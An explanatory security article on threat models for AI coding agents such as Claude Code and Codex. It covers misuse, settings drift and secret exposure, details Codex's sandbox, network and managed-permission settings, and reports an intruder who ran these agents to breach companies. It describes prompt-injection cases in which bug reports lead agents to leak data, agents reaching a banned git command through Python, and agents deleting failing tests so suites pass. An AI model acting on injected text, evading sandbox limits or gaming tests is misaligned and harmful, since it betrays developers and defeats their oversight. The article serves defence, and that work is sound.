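# Threat model for coding agents in developer environments: misuse, drift and exposure

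## What a coding agent can reach and how that creates risk

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands, edit code and call other tools over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Cursor and GitHub Copilot put agents inside a code editor. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests" and the agent works on it, often for a long time without help, on the developer's machine or a rented one. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) reports that weekly use of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest among people who are not developers.

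A threat model for a coding agent sets out what its owner wants to protect and how that could be harmed. Much of the danger comes from access that works as designed. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, traces many of the risks to excess privilege rather than to new software flaws. In these cases, the agent has more authority than its task needs, and every command it starts runs with that authority.

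### The working loop

A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, carries out actions. Bolin (2026) describes this process for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness puts the developer's request into a prompt, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the developer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model sends a message instead of another request, which can happen after hundreds of tool calls.

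Claude Code works in much the same way. For the failing tests, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a likely sequence: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the suite again. The model chooses each command as it goes, based on what the last one returned, so text from a log or web page influences what runs next.

Codex sends the conversation so far, including command output, with every new request to the model, until the harness replaces it with a shorter version to save room. If a command prints a password, Codex therefore sends that password to the model's provider repeatedly.

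### Why the agent has the developer's access

The harness normally runs under the developer's own user account, so the operating system gives its commands the same rights as any other program the developer starts. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

An agent with command-line access to a developer's laptop can typically find an SSH key for logging in to servers, an access token for the code host GitHub, a stored login for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing packages (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*). Some of these secrets are stored in files and others in environment variables, which are named values that a shell passes to each program it starts. Anyone who holds these secrets can use them from any machine, and a service that receives the developer's token cannot distinguish whether the developer or the agent sent it. If the laptop is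 on a company network, the agent can usually reach the internal services there too.

New tools tend to add to the credentials a coding agent can reach. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue narrower permissions that expire.

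Goel ran a small experiment on how readily an agent uses access its task doesn't require. The agent, built on GPT-5.1, had five tools, and Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences. In 40% of runs, the agent used the shell for a job that needed only its file tools. In the scenario about environment variables, it accessed the secrets in every run. Ten runs per scenario of a purpose-built agent on an older model can't establish how often today's products would do this, but they do show that an agent can use unneeded access without being asked to.

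Two kinds of control can narrow the access an agent inherits. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a container, limits what the agent's commands can read, write and connect to. An approval policy sets out when the agent must stop and get permission. Together with the network and login settings, these controls make up a session's posture. Both controls leave gaps. Codex uses a sandbox by default when it runs locally, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, while Claude Code ships with its sandbox off. In both products, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not tools from MCP servers. Anthropic warns that once a developer approves a shell command in Claude Code without a sandbox, that command can write anywhere the user account can.

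Developers have a decent reason for giving agents broad access. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue that an agent is useful because it can compile code, read the error, fix it and install a missing library without asking. They concede that confirming every command would prevent unintended actions, but say it would also turn the agent back into a chatbot. They expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all", though they base this on experience and offer no measurements.

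### What is worth protecting

Source code is the obvious asset. A competitor may want to read it, but an attacker may prefer to change it, because the company will then deliver the change to its customers. Secrets matter because they give access to other systems. Deployment rights, the power to publish a package or put new code into production, are easy to underestimate because the agent may hold them only indirectly. Goel describes an agent that is confined to a container but can still trigger the company's build pipeline, whose jobs run with production credentials that the agent lacks. Customer data reaches developer machines through database logins, test copies and logs.

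Session records are an asset that the agent itself creates. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the developer's disk so that the developer can resume or rewind a session. The security firm SpecterOps built a tool to map files like these that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI leave behind. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes them as often open to anything that runs with the user's access. The record of a single session, or trace, can contain pieces of every other asset on the list, such as code, keys that a command printed, and rows from a customer table.

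### Misuse, drift and exposure

Misuse occurs when someone who is not entitled to the agent's access uses it, such as an intruder on the machine or the holder of a stolen account. It depends mainly on the agent's ability to run commands and connect to other systems, and the harm is theft or sabotage carried out with valid credentials. Goel describes a company-wide agent that can read more repositories than any one employee can. Someone who takes over one employee's account can ask the agent for the contents of repositories that the employee cannot open, without exploiting a software flaw. Ganesan reports that in the 2025 attack on the build tool Nx, malicious packages used AI command-line tools already installed on victims' machines to search for secrets, and took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

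Drift is a difference between the sandbox and approval settings an organisation expects and those actually in force. It can happen without malicious intent. A developer may click "don't ask again" to get through an afternoon's work, and the permission stays in force afterwards. If a required package is missing on a new laptop, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Updates can also cause drift. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in a mode where a second model reviews most actions in place of the developer. Earlier versions did so only on certain subscription plans, so a company on another plan that relied on the old default would have drifted by installing the update. Drift can affect all of the agent's capabilities, because settings govern each of them. It does no harm on its own, but it removes a barrier that would have contained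 some other problem.

Exposure is sensitive material reaching people or systems that should not have it, mainly through records of the agent's work. Ordinary operation can cause it. If the agent reads a file that contains a key, or runs a build that fails and prints one, the key goes into the trace, to the provider, and perhaps into telemetry, the records sent to a monitoring system. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, notes that listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of the shared repository but does not stop an agent from reading it. Exposure depends on the agent's ability to read data and connect to other systems. The harm may come much later, when somebody finds the key and uses it.

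These risks can also be classified in other ways. Goel uses six classes, named mostly after technical mechanisms. OpenAI (2026) sorts alerts about its own use of Codex after the fact into expected behaviour, benign mistakes and activity that warrants escalation. Dividing the risks into misuse, drift and exposure is useful mainly because each calls for a different response. A security team cuts off access after misuse, restores settings after drift, and replaces the leaked secret and tracks down copies after exposure. A single incident can require all of these responses.

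| Capability | Misuse | Drift | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | An intruder has the agent search for keys and customer data | Folders that policy closes are open to the agent | File contents enter the trace and go to the model provider |
| Run | An intruder's commands carry the developer's logins | Commands run outside the sandbox or without the expected approval | Command output prints secrets into logs |
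| Edit | An outsider gets a harmful change into code or build scripts | The agent can rewrite files that policy protects, perhaps its own settings | The agent copies a secret into a file that the developer later publishes |
| Connect | Stolen material leaves the machine, or an intruder reaches internal services | Hosts that someone approved once remain open | The agent posts private material in a public place |

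The worst outcomes require more than one kind of access. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must restrict both files and network, because an agent with free network access can send out the SSH keys it reads, and one with free file access can tamper with the system to regain network access. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper about a Linux sandbox, discusses a related combination known as the "lethal trifecta", in which one session has private data, a way to communicate with the outside and exposure to untrusted content. Wang and Zheng doubt that a single sandbox can separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. They instead split a task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access.

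### Prompt injection

Untrusted content creates a risk of prompt injection, in which the agent follows text it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The text can come from almost any material the agent processes. OWASP's list includes bug reports, comments on proposed changes, README files, error messages, web pages and replies from MCP servers. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the model receiving the developer's request and untrusted files as one stream of tokens, with no structural mark to separate instructions from data. An injection can make a coding agent run commands with the developer's privileges, whereas in a chatbot it produces bad text that the user can ignore.

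Liu and colleagues tested 314 hostile texts on Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found success rates between 41% and 84%. These rates are out of date because they come from 2025 versions of both products, but the explanation for them is less dated.

Prompt injection is hard to classify among the three risks because the outsider has no account, steals no password and starts no process. Every login in the logs belongs to the developer, who was at the keyboard. Prompt injection counts here as misuse because someone not entitled to the agent's access is directing it, and that person's aims determine the harm. It could also be described as bad judgement by the model or a software flaw. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with authority acts for a party that has none.

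The usual remedies for misuse do not stop malicious content from triggering an agent's actions. Changing passwords does not help when nobody has stolen one. Fixed permissions do not help either because, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, they do not distinguish an action the developer asked for from one that malicious content triggered. Giving each session less authority does help. Ganesan recounts a 2025 incident in which a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish the contents of private ones. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the private ones.

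This kind of misuse can also cause drift. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw that let Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, modify its own configuration file. An attacker could therefore use injected text to make the agent add commands to the list it ran automatically. For this reason, Claude Code's sandbox, when on, blocks shell commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files.

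### When the settings are right and the model is wrong

An agent can do damage even when every setting is exactly as the organisation wants it. Goel's threat model assumes agents that are "benign but fallible", and OWASP describes agents altering files outside the task or deleting a failing test to make the rest pass. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that were barred from the git command but reached git through a Python script. Gore tested Codex and Claude Code against a fixed set of security challenges and found that the model's own variability produced inconsistent security outcomes.

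None of that is drift. An organisation can test for drift by comparing the settings in force with the documented settings. If they match, restoring them will fix nothing, and the organisation needs a tighter limit, better review or a better model. Misjudgement is a cause rather than a fourth risk, and it often leads to exposure.

Many teams put rules such as "never push to the main branch" in a text file that the agent reads at the start of a session. These rules are only advice to the model, and the harness does not enforce them. Vyskočil and colleagues report that some agents break an instruction, apologise and soon break it again. If a company's only barrier against an action is a sentence in that file, it has no setting for that action that could drift.

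### How drift enlarges a small misuse: an invented example

Suppose a payments company requires every developer to use Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox is set to block access to the folders that hold cloud credentials and customer test data, and to allow connections only to the code host and the package registry. A developer gets a new Linux laptop that lacks a package the sandbox depends on, so Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. It now asks for approval for commands that used to run without prompts. The developer gets tired of the prompts and saves a permission that lets the project's diagnostic script run without approval.

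A week later, a stranger files a bug report with a line asking for a full diagnostic bundle to be sent to an outside address. The agent reads the report and complies. On a colleague's laptop, where the sandbox works, the script couldn't open the two folders or reach the address, so no data would leave. On the new laptop, where the sandbox isn't working, the script sends out cloud keys and several thousand customer records. It also prints part of what it collected, which leaves copies of that part in the trace and in the company's monitoring system, where a few hundred employees can search for them.

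The company could have prevented this with one more line of configuration. Claude Code has a setting that prevents it from starting when the sandbox is unavailable, and administrators can enforce that setting on every machine.

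## How OpenAI's Codex defines its expected permissions

Codex is a good example for measuring drift because each of its permissions is a named setting with a few possible values, and administrators can lock many of those values centrally.

### Sandbox mode and approval policy

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and the approval policy. The table gives OpenAI's descriptions of the three sandbox modes under the usual approval policy, `on-request`.

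| Sandbox mode | Editing files | Running commands | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Codex asks first | Codex asks first | Codex asks first |
| `workspace-write` | Free inside the workspace; Codex asks before editing elsewhere | Routine commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt | Off by default; Codex asks first |
| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limit | No sandbox limit | No sandbox limit |

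The workspace is the folder in which the developer started Codex, plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Developers can add other folders to it.

Both `read-only` and `workspace-write` restrict writing far more than reading. Even in its default mode, the Codex desktop app can read any file on the user's computer, according to *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide for administrators by the security company PromptArmor. A company that wants to keep SSH keys away from the agent therefore has to add its own rule against reading them. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration file from its Chinese documentation, shows that commands also inherit all of the developer's environment variables by default, including those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names.

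Under `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to act outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask. Under `granular`, some kinds of prompt still reach the user and Codex automatically rejects the others. Approval requests normally go to the developer, but an organisation can send them to a second agent instead. Doing so doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

The approval setting `never` stops the prompts without widening the sandbox, so a session with `read-only` and `never` can only read files, which suits an automated job on a build server. OpenAI defines full access as `danger-full-access` combined with `never`. Because `never` appears in both the most and the least restrictive configurations, a record of a session's permissions needs both the sandbox mode and the approval setting.

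Until August 2026, Codex had a stricter approval policy called `untrusted`, which allowed known-safe read-only commands to run automatically and required approval for everything else. OpenAI removed it in version 0.149.0 (Crosley, *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, 2026). Codex now fails to start if a developer's configuration still contains the old value. Crosley recommends switching to `on-request`, but concedes that this is less safe in a writable workspace because commands inside the sandbox run without a prompt.

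The change also made some published advice obsolete. In May, PromptArmor had recommended `untrusted` as the only permitted policy for companies seeking to balance risk and usefulness. OpenAI's documentation still listed it as an option on 25 August, five days after its removal. A company that took its expected settings from PromptArmor's guide would have required a value that no up-to-date session could match.

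Companies that want a prompt for particular commands can now use command rules. A rule matches the beginning of a command and either lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, makes Codex ask each time, or forbids the command. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. Codex also adds a rule when a developer puts a command on the allow list from the terminal, so these rules can accumulate without an administrator seeing them.

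### Defaults and protected folders

When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`. Otherwise, it recommends `read-only`. In some setups, it stays in `read-only` until the developer marks the folder as trusted. Commands have no network access in any of these cases.

The default mode therefore depends on the folder, and sources describe it differently. OpenAI's sample configuration gives `read-only` as the default, while slides from a UT Austin course give `workspace-write` for a fresh installation. An organisation that writes "use the default" in its policy has not specified a value anyone can check.

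Even inside a writable workspace, the `.git` folder, which holds the project's version history, stays read-only, as do `.codex` and `.agents` where those exist as directories. The protection covers everything inside these folders. It matters most for `.codex`, which can contain the project's Codex settings. An agent that could edit that folder could loosen its own limits, as the Amp flaw described earlier allowed. Because saving a commit writes to `.git`, it has to happen outside the sandbox.

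### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

On macOS, Codex runs commands under Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which restricts a command's view of the file system, and seccomp, which filters its requests to the kernel. In Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, Codex uses the same sandbox as on Linux.

Codex also has a native Windows sandbox with two levels. The `elevated` level can use separate low-privilege user accounts and firewall rules. The `unelevated` level has weaker network isolation and cannot enforce some combinations of file rules. Two Windows laptops with the same sandbox mode can therefore have different protection.

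Codex refuses to run a command if macOS cannot enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. On Linux and Windows, it also refuses policies that the available sandbox doesn't support. This default is safer than that of Claude Code, which ran commands without a sandbox in the payments company example because a package was missing.

A policy can still be weaker on one operating system than on another. Administrators can forbid Codex to read certain paths, such as `~/.ssh`. On native Windows, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, that rule blocks Codex's direct file tools but not shell commands. A company could therefore have the same rule on every machine, yet shell commands could still read the SSH keys on its Windows laptops.

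Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside Docker, a common program for running containers. In that case, OpenAI advises making the container itself the boundary and running Codex inside it with `danger-full-access`, a setting that would be alarming on a laptop but is expected here. OpenAI recommends this only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could still send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

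### Network rules

In Codex, the `network_access` setting gives commands network access and is off by default. A separate setting, `network_proxy`, limits where commands can connect by passing traffic through a local program that checks each destination. Turning on the proxy does not turn on network access. If a developer turns on network access without the proxy, commands can connect anywhere, even if the configuration lists permitted domains. A reviewer who looks only at that list could easily miss that it has no effect.

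With both settings on, the rules work as an allowlist, so commands can reach an outside destination only if a rule allows it. A rule can name one host, all subdomains of a domain, or the domain together with its subdomains. A single asterisk permits every public host. If one rule allows a host and another denies it, the denial takes precedence, so an administrator can permit a broad group of hosts and still exclude one of them.

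Codex also blocks private addresses by default, which are those of the developer's own machine and hosts on the internal network. Services at these addresses often have weak login checks because their owners assume that only insiders can connect. A broad wildcard doesn't unblock them, and neither does a rule for a public-looking name that resolves to a private address. A developer who needs a local service has to allow its exact address, or `localhost`.

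This check relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into addresses. Codex looks up the name before allowing a connection, and blocks it if the lookup fails or returns a private address. However, an attacker who controls the DNS records for an allowed name could return a public address for the check and a private one for the connection itself, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because Codex doesn't force the connection to use the address it checked. OpenAI advises companies that expect hostile DNS to also enforce limits at a lower layer, for example with a firewall.

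The domain rules, like the rest of the sandbox, apply only to commands, so web search and connectors to other apps have separate controls. Codex normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains. It searches live pages if someone turns that setting on, or by default when it has full access. The index reduces the chance that a newly planted page reaches the agent, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

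### The cloud version

Codex can also run in containers that OpenAI manages, where it has no access to the developer's machine. Each task there starts with a setup phase that has network access and can use secrets, for example to download private packages. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment.

The order matters because the model reads untrusted material only in the agent phase. A prompt injection in a bug report can influence the agent, but the agent no longer has the configured secrets and, by default, has no network connection to send data over. This protection fails if a setup script copies a secret into a file that stays in the container.

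Users set the network access of their own Codex cloud environments, which PromptArmor considers a weak point. It rates unrestricted access a critical risk and OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies a high risk. That list includes azure.com, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used to demonstrate data theft from Codex. PromptArmor reported in May 2026 that the attack still worked. It advises companies to keep network access off or approve a short list of domains for each use.

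### Managed configuration

Administrators can set Codex's permissions across a company through requirements and managed defaults. Requirements are limits that users cannot override. Managed defaults are starting values that users can change during a session, but Codex applies them again the next time it starts.

If a user picks a value that a requirement forbids, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. In the desktop app, forbidden modes are greyed out in the permissions menu, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to that menu. Managed defaults override a developer's configuration file and command-line options only at launch, so PromptArmor advises companies not to treat them as a firm barrier. If a company sets "network off" only in its defaults, a developer can turn the network on after launch without breaking any rule that Codex enforces.

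Requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, Apple's device management system or a file on the machine, in that order of priority. Codex applies this order to each setting separately, so if the cloud policy fixes only the sandbox mode, the local file can still fix the approval policy.

If a user belongs to several groups, Codex applies only the first matching group rule rather than combining all the matching rules. Suppose a contractor on the data team matches a contractor rule that permits only the `read-only` sandbox mode, followed by a data team rule that permits only the `on-request` approval policy. Codex applies the sandbox limit and leaves the approval policy open. An administrator who expected both rules to apply would create this gap without changing any settings on the contractor's laptop.

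The cloud policy can also be missing. Codex keeps a signed copy on the machine and fetches a new one when that copy expires or belongs to a different login. If there is no valid copy and the fetch fails, OpenAI writes, Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer." This keeps developers working during an outage, but the strictest part of the policy can disappear when a service is slow to respond. A company can reduce this danger by also placing its essential requirements on each machine, since lower-priority sources fill in settings that the cloud policy leaves open.

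OpenAI is also changing how companies specify Codex's permissions. Permission profiles, still in beta, combine file and network rules in one named policy and are meant to replace the sandbox modes. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the old `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex applies the old settings and ignores the selected profile instead of merging the two.

Administrators can prevent this with a managed list of permitted profiles, which makes Codex use the new system. Codex then denies every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions. OpenAI suggests keeping the old sandbox requirement until every machine runs version 0.138.0 or later.

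### OpenAI's settings for its own staff

In May 2026, OpenAI published part of the configuration that its own employees use. The requirements permit only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, which rules out full access. The network proxy is on and automatically allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login page. The configuration blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Web search uses only OpenAI's index. OpenAI also restricts logins to its company workspace and collects logs of the agent's actions.

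Other choices favour convenience. Codex can write to employees' `~/development` folder, so an agent working on one project can edit others stored there. It can also connect to services on the developer's own machine, although the default settings block this. A second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox and approves the low-risk ones. Command rules let Codex work outside the sandbox without asking for approval when it views proposed code changes on GitHub or inspects Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers.

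The Kubernetes rule shows how hard it is to write a harmless exception. It covers commands that begin with `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` or `kubectl logs`, which change nothing. But `kubectl get` can retrieve cluster secrets if the developer's login permits it, and logs can contain customer data. OpenAI may have other controls that prevent such exposure. Its account doesn't say how often the sandbox blocked an action or how often an employee's settings differed from the policy, so it shows what a careful company chose but not how well those choices worked.

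OpenAI applies these settings through all three sources of requirements and varies some by team and environment. An auditor would therefore need to know which settings apply to a given employee before treating a difference as drift.

### One command under three postures

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a charting library to a project. The agent proposes a command that downloads the library from a public package registry. The package's installation script fetches another file from a domain nobody at the company has seen.

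Under **`read-only` with `never`**, the sandbox blocks the file writes and network access that the installation needs. Codex cannot ask for an exception, so the command fails without connecting to the unfamiliar domain, and the agent reports that it could not install the library.

**`workspace-write` with `on-request`.** With the network off, the command cannot reach the registry, so Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. The developer sees an ordinary installation command and probably approves it. The approval covers everything the command starts, so the installation script runs with the developer's full access. It can contact the unfamiliar domain and read or change files outside the project.

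With a domain list like OpenAI's, the installation can begin inside the sandbox without a prompt if the list includes the registry. The proxy blocks the script's connection to the unfamiliar domain, and Codex prompts the developer about that domain specifically. The developer can refuse, and either way the script cannot write outside the workspace.

Under `danger-full-access` with `never`, the command runs immediately and the script contacts the domain without a prompt, so the developer may never learn that it did.

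The UT Austin slides also show why developers loosen these settings. Their example configuration turns network access on because, according to the note beside it, installations fail otherwise. Without the proxy, that line lets the agent reach any destination on the internet, although the installations need only one or two registries.

### Drift as a list of differences

Drift can be defined exactly when settings are named. For each setting *s*, let *R(s)* be the set of values the organisation permits and *a(s)* the value in force in a session. A session's drift is the list of settings for which *a(s)* is not in *R(s)*, with the permitted and actual values for each.

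Here is an invented comparison for one laptop.

| Setting | Required | In force | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` or `workspace-write` | `workspace-write` | No |
| Approval policy | `on-request` | `on-request` | No |
| Network access | On or off | On | No |
| Network proxy | On | Off | Yes |
| Permitted domains | Code host and package registry | Code host and package registry | No |
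| Web search | OpenAI's index or disabled | OpenAI's index | No |
| Commands allowed outside the sandbox | Viewing proposed code changes | Viewing proposed code changes; anything that begins with `python` | Yes |

This laptop would pass a quick check, since its sandbox mode and approval policy are both correct. But its commands can connect anywhere, because the domain list has no effect without the proxy. The agent can also run any Python program outside the sandbox without asking, which defeats most of the sandbox's purpose. A list of the differences is more useful than a count, because a count would make this laptop look better than one with five trivial deviations.

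The comparison has to use the settings in force, which configuration files may not show. OpenAI advises administrators to compare local files with the managed policy periodically "to catch drift". That would catch the Python rule if the comparison included the file where Codex stores such rules. It would miss a setting that a developer changed during a session, or a session that started without the cloud policy.

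Software bugs can also cause a session's permissions to differ from those in the configuration files. Crosley reports that before version 0.149.0, a resumed session could lose its permission profile without warning and use the current defaults. Codex now restores the saved settings, so a resumed session can have an older policy than the current configuration. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, version 0.170.0, released on 18 November 2026, fixed a bug that made permission updates and child threads lose existing sandbox restrictions. Neither bug would have been visible in the configuration file.

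A developer can see the active permissions by typing `/status` in a session. Across a company, Codex's telemetry can report the sandbox mode and approval policy at the start of each session, but that record doesn't include later changes. The comparison should also include the software version and operating system, because the same settings can give different protection on different machines.

### Harm without drift

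In April 2026, PromptArmor reported a flaw to OpenAI that could let a prompt injection make Codex send out the full text of sensitive emails. The attack worked in the default permissions mode and needed no action from the user. Domain rules also cannot establish that a permitted site is safe, and many ordinary services let anyone with an account upload data. Edits inside the workspace can cause harm later, because the agent is allowed to change a build script that the developer or the company's build server may then run without a sandbox.

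The definition also requires a policy to compare against. Codex fetches cloud requirements only when a developer signs in with a company ChatGPT account on a Business or Enterprise plan. If a developer uses a personal account on a personal laptop, the company hasn't specified the settings and can't see them. Codex's requirements don't apply to Claude Code or Cursor, even on the same machine. A report that shows no drift in Codex may therefore cover only some of the agents in use.

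Finally, a command may be able to get around a sandbox by using programs outside it. Docker, for example, runs outside the sandbox and often has wide rights over the machine. If the policy lets a sandboxed command communicate with Docker, the command can use Docker to carry out an action that the sandbox would have blocked. Codex's network sandbox blocks such connections by default, and OpenAI advises allowing them only sparingly. Sandboxes can also have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes one that could make Codex treat a folder chosen by the model as writable.

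## An intruder who ran Claude Code and Codex on a compromised server

The Codex settings described above restrain an agent only while its owner controls the machine. In June 2026, the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. It describes an intruder who controlled someone else's server, ran Claude Code and Codex on it, and used them to attack other organisations. Files on the server documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

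### How OALABS recovered the sessions

The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, noticed the intrusion and downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning up the machine. The attacker had kept complete copies of both agents there, and these agents save their sessions to the local disk, so the researchers obtained his prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning, and a record of requests that safeguards blocked as policy violations. If he had only relayed traffic through the server, the directory would have held little about his use of AI.

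There were more than 1,000 sessions, so OALABS had Claude write a program to help sort and analyse them. Claude's safeguards blocked the researchers several times while they were building it.

The attacker had stolen his copy of Claude Code, as the date order of the sessions showed. A software developer had been using it on a rented server, partly for website design. The attacker broke into that server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February he copied everything, including the developer's session history, to a machine he controlled. The agent's own logs contain these dates because he used Claude during the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), his working directory also held compressed archives of other stolen Claude installations, so he probably did this routinely. SpecterOps warns that a copied installation can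 include a login token that lets its holder act as the owner.

### How the attacker and the agents divided the work

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least one generation behind the best models available when OALABS published its report. The table follows the division of work in VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*.

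| Who | Work |
|---|---|
| The attacker | Chose targets and goals, supplied credentials, wrote the prompts |
| Claude Code | Found exposed services, researched known flaws, wrote and ran attack code, collected credentials, searched databases, wrote a report on each victim |
| Codex | Researched how criminals sell access to companies, reviewed reports, checked suspicious processes on the attacker's own servers |

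Many of the prompts were vague. One was simply "recon this", which left Claude to decide what to look for and how.

HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI's Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that Claude collected entire production databases, invoices, financial records, personal data and cloud credentials. Claude also ranked the victims by how much money their data might bring in.

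The attacker's most ambitious target was a Bitcoin payment server that held almost 70 bitcoin. He copied its encrypted wallet database and asked Claude to plan a search for the password that would run on 14 machines he had already broken into, some of them government servers. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, values the bitcoin at $4 million and reports that the theft failed. The logs contain no evidence that he made money from any of the breaches, though they would not show a sale he arranged without the agents.

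### Where the agents refused

Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data, according to Help Net Security. HEAL Security reports that the agents also tended to refuse when he targeted individuals and families.

Ten violations in 1,000 sessions is a low number, but it isn't a refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and some of the intruder's were harmless, such as help with his résumé. The count also seems to leave out some refusals. VPNCentral reports that Codex declined to scan live targets without authorisation, to navigate the dark web and to print an API key, yet the logs contain only one Codex violation. Presumably the model declined the other requests in ordinary replies.

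Codex refused direct hacking tasks more often than Claude did. This is weak evidence about which product is safer, because the attacker gave them different work and used Codex much less.

The refusals had limited value because the attacker already had the data by the time he asked what it was worth. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found a similar case in the logs it studied in August 2026. A man with little understanding of programming had an AI model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. He appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The model objected repeatedly once his purpose became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

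### Whether the agents lowered the skill required

OALABS believes the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator" because the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that he seemed to lack.

The sessions contain both the instructions and the resulting commands, so they are good evidence that Claude chose the steps and wrote the code. They are weaker evidence of what the attacker could have done himself, because people also write short prompts when they are busy or lazy. Cisco Talos describes a bulk email platform operator who gave his agent instructions such as "u do it". Talos rated him a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator, who understood sender reputation and supplied several of the platform's design ideas.

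Nobody knows how the OALABS attacker would have fared without agents. He used flaws that were already public, and ready-made attack programs for such flaws often circulate online, so he might have breached some companies without agents. Unskilled intruders relied on those programs long before coding agents existed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" to mean the difference AI makes to an attack's speed, scale and depth. A session log isn't enough to measure uplift because it covers only the attack with AI. To measure it, researchers could give people of similar experience the same practice network, let half of them use an agent, and compare how far and how quickly each group got. Without such a comparison, the claim that the agents lowered the skill required remains an inference, though a plausible one here because the attacker did so little of the technical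 work himself.

Anthropic claims more broadly that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It says lone criminals and a hacktivist ran campaigns against many victims, work that a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. Cisco Talos, however, concludes that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can do for them. In its logs, novices produced working malicious tools with limited functions and had trouble improving them. Even the experienced mail operator spent much of his time having the AI fix problems that its earlier changes had caused. A standard check that helps email providers trust a sender failed throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting his messages.

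These findings are compatible if agents help beginners get started without making them as capable as experts. The OALABS case fits this reading. The attacker got into many systems using known flaws, then failed to steal bitcoin and left a complete record of his work.

### Attackers who leave logs behind

That record exists because he was careless. He asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. From this and other evidence, the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

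Other studies of this kind also depend on attackers' mistakes. The DFIR Report (2026) describes an operation that used Claude Code while collecting tens of thousands of configuration files for their credentials. Investigators could study it because the server was exposed. Cisco Talos says the same of its own sources: "Fortunately, actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts."

If careless attackers also tend to be less skilled, recovered logs will make low-skill attackers look more common among attackers who use AI than they are. Careful professionals who delete their sessions, or never keep them on a compromised server, won't be in the sample. The logs can also make amateurs look more successful than they are, because beginners who never break into a server leave no sessions there to find. OALABS's attacker came to light only because he had already taken over a server. Nobody can therefore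 calculate from these cases what share of attackers are amateurs or how often an amateur with an agent succeeds.

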